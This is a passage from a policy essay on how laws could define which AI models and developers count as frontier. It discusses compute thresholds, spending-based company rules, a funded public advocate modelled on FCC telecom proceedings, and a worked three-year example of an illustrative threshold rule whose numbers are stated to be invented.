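A model could also leave the frontier class once regulators understand it well enough. *Legal Considerations* describes a definition of this kind. It is similar to the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which American manufacturers need permission to make a chemical that is not on the government's list of known substances. Such a definition would keep the class small without anyone changing a numerical threshold, but officials might understand a model well and still find it dangerous.

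### Paying someone to argue the public's side

Until 1999 the FCC could compare the local companies' studies with those of AT&T and MCI. The settlement put AT&T and most of the large local companies on the same side. The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecom, told the FCC that the reform would serve the public interest only if it clearly benefited consumers. The FCC treated agreement among companies that normally opposed each other as strong evidence that the plan was balanced, although no consumer group belonged to the coalition.

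The challenge came from a Texas state office that represents utility customers and a national association of similar offices. They questioned X and the size of a $650 million yearly fund that helped pay for telephone lines in high-cost areas. The association's own study put the right amount at $336 million. FCC staff thought the study had serious flaws, but their corrected version gave $593 million, which they used as the bottom of their range of reasonable amounts. The FCC kept both numbers, but the advocates had forced it to justify them, which no member of the coalition had any reason to do.

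A law on AI thresholds could create a similar office and charge developers for it. A budget of $3 million would cost 12 developers $250,000 each. The office would need access to confidential test results, money to commission its own tests and a clear right to sue. It would also need a definition of the public it represents, because people who want cheap AI tools and people worried about accidents may want different thresholds. Without such an office, consultation tends to involve only companies. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, wants the federal government to consult the private sector when writing its new definition and mentions no other group.

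### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose developer-based rules. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

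They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, so the trigger would need less revision. It would also avoid questions about compute that are getting harder to answer. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, do the lost operations count? Does training ever end for a model that keeps learning while people use it? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, is a small model built on that design covered too? Regulators in different states might answer differently, and developers could plan their work to avoid being covered.

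Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival state steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They propose that companies report at regular intervals on what they have found in all their systems, with extra reports before major decisions, so that nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

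A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier any trick would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for bookkeeping, because the same chips and engineers serve both research and paying customers. A company spending $1.1 billion on research could find reasons to record $150 million of it as the expense of serving customers.

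They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer, beyond a separate company-based rule if there are only a few such companies and heavy spending on defences if there are many. DeepSeek's influence despite its small size makes this a practical problem, and is one reason to agree with Arnold and Bernardo, who for now prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-based ones.

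A spending trigger also goes out of date. A company whose research budget doubles every year goes from $125 million to $1 billion in three years. Compute grows much faster, so a spending trigger does need less revision, but a legislature would still have to update it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed approach, in which one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the rules. California's law already does part of this. This approach still has the difficulties of counting compute, but it covers risks that a rule about individual models would miss.

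### An illustrative rule over three years

The following rule combines these choices. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

- Each July, developers confidentially report their largest training runs. The threshold for the next calendar year is 20% of the second-ranked developer's largest run, but it can't change by more than a factor of three in a year.
- This number takes effect automatically unless the agency publishes a different one, within the same limit, with reasons.
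- Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research must protect their systems and report incidents, whatever models they have. Models above the threshold also need safety testing and a public report.
- The agency can designate a model below the threshold if it solves at least half the tasks in a published test of dangerous abilities. An expert panel or a publicly funded advocate can ask for this, and the agency must answer in writing within 60 days.
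- A developer can dispute only the compute count or the test result, and the duties apply in the meantime.
- A model leaves the class when its compute is below half the threshold and its developer shows that it solves fewer than half the tasks.

| Year | Record run | Second-ranked developer's largest run | 20% of that run | Threshold for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
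| 1 | 4 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

In year 1, the leading developer trains a model with five times as much compute as the old record. If the threshold were 20% of the record, it would rise to 8 × 10^26 and exempt the second-ranked developer's 5 × 10^26 model, which was among the best in the world a year earlier. Under the illustrative rule, the threshold only doubles, so that model stays covered.

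In year 2, a second developer catches up and the formula gives 10^27, but the limit on changes holds the threshold at 6 × 10^26. A year later the formula gives 5 × 10^27, but the threshold can rise only to 1.8 × 10^27. As long as training runs grow fivefold a year and the threshold can only triple, the threshold will fall further behind each year and cover more ordinary models. The agency can't correct this, because the limit applies to it too. A sixfold limit would have avoided the problem here, but it would also let the agency lower the threshold sixfold in a single year.

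In February of year 2, a startup releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of the threshold then in force. It solves 55% of the dangerous tasks, the same share as the 5 × 10^26 model. The startup spends $80 million a year on research, so neither automatic trigger covers it. The public advocate requests a designation in March, and the agency tests the model and designates it in May. If the startup runs the model on its own computers, the rule still works, but three months late. If it published the model's files in February, the agency can regulate the startup but not the copies. The law could require developers to run the test before releasing any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which would have covered this model but not one trained with 8 × 10^24.

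The startup sues in July. It argues that the agency has no power over models below the threshold, but this fails because the law explicitly grants that power. The startup has to comply during the case unless a judge suspends the designation, so it gains little from delay. Its better argument is about the test, because the agency has to explain why it chose half the tasks and not 40% or 60%, and how many attempts a model gets at each. If the agency can't, the court may send the pass mark back in November of year 3, as the D.C. Circuit sent back the FCC's 6.0%. The compute threshold would survive because it doesn't depend on the test, but every other designation would be in doubt. The court could delay its ruling's effect while the agency wrote a better explanation, as happened in 1999.

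The following January, the threshold rises to 1.8 × 10^27, leaving the 5 × 10^26 model below half of it. If compute alone decided when a model leaves the class, the rule would exempt this model but still cover the startup's, which has the same dangerous abilities, and the startup would have strong grounds to complain of unequal treatment. The exit test prevents this by keeping both models in the class. It also keeps every other old model that can still solve half the tasks, so the class grows each year even though the threshold follows the frontier. A legislature that wanted a small class would have to exempt some of those models.
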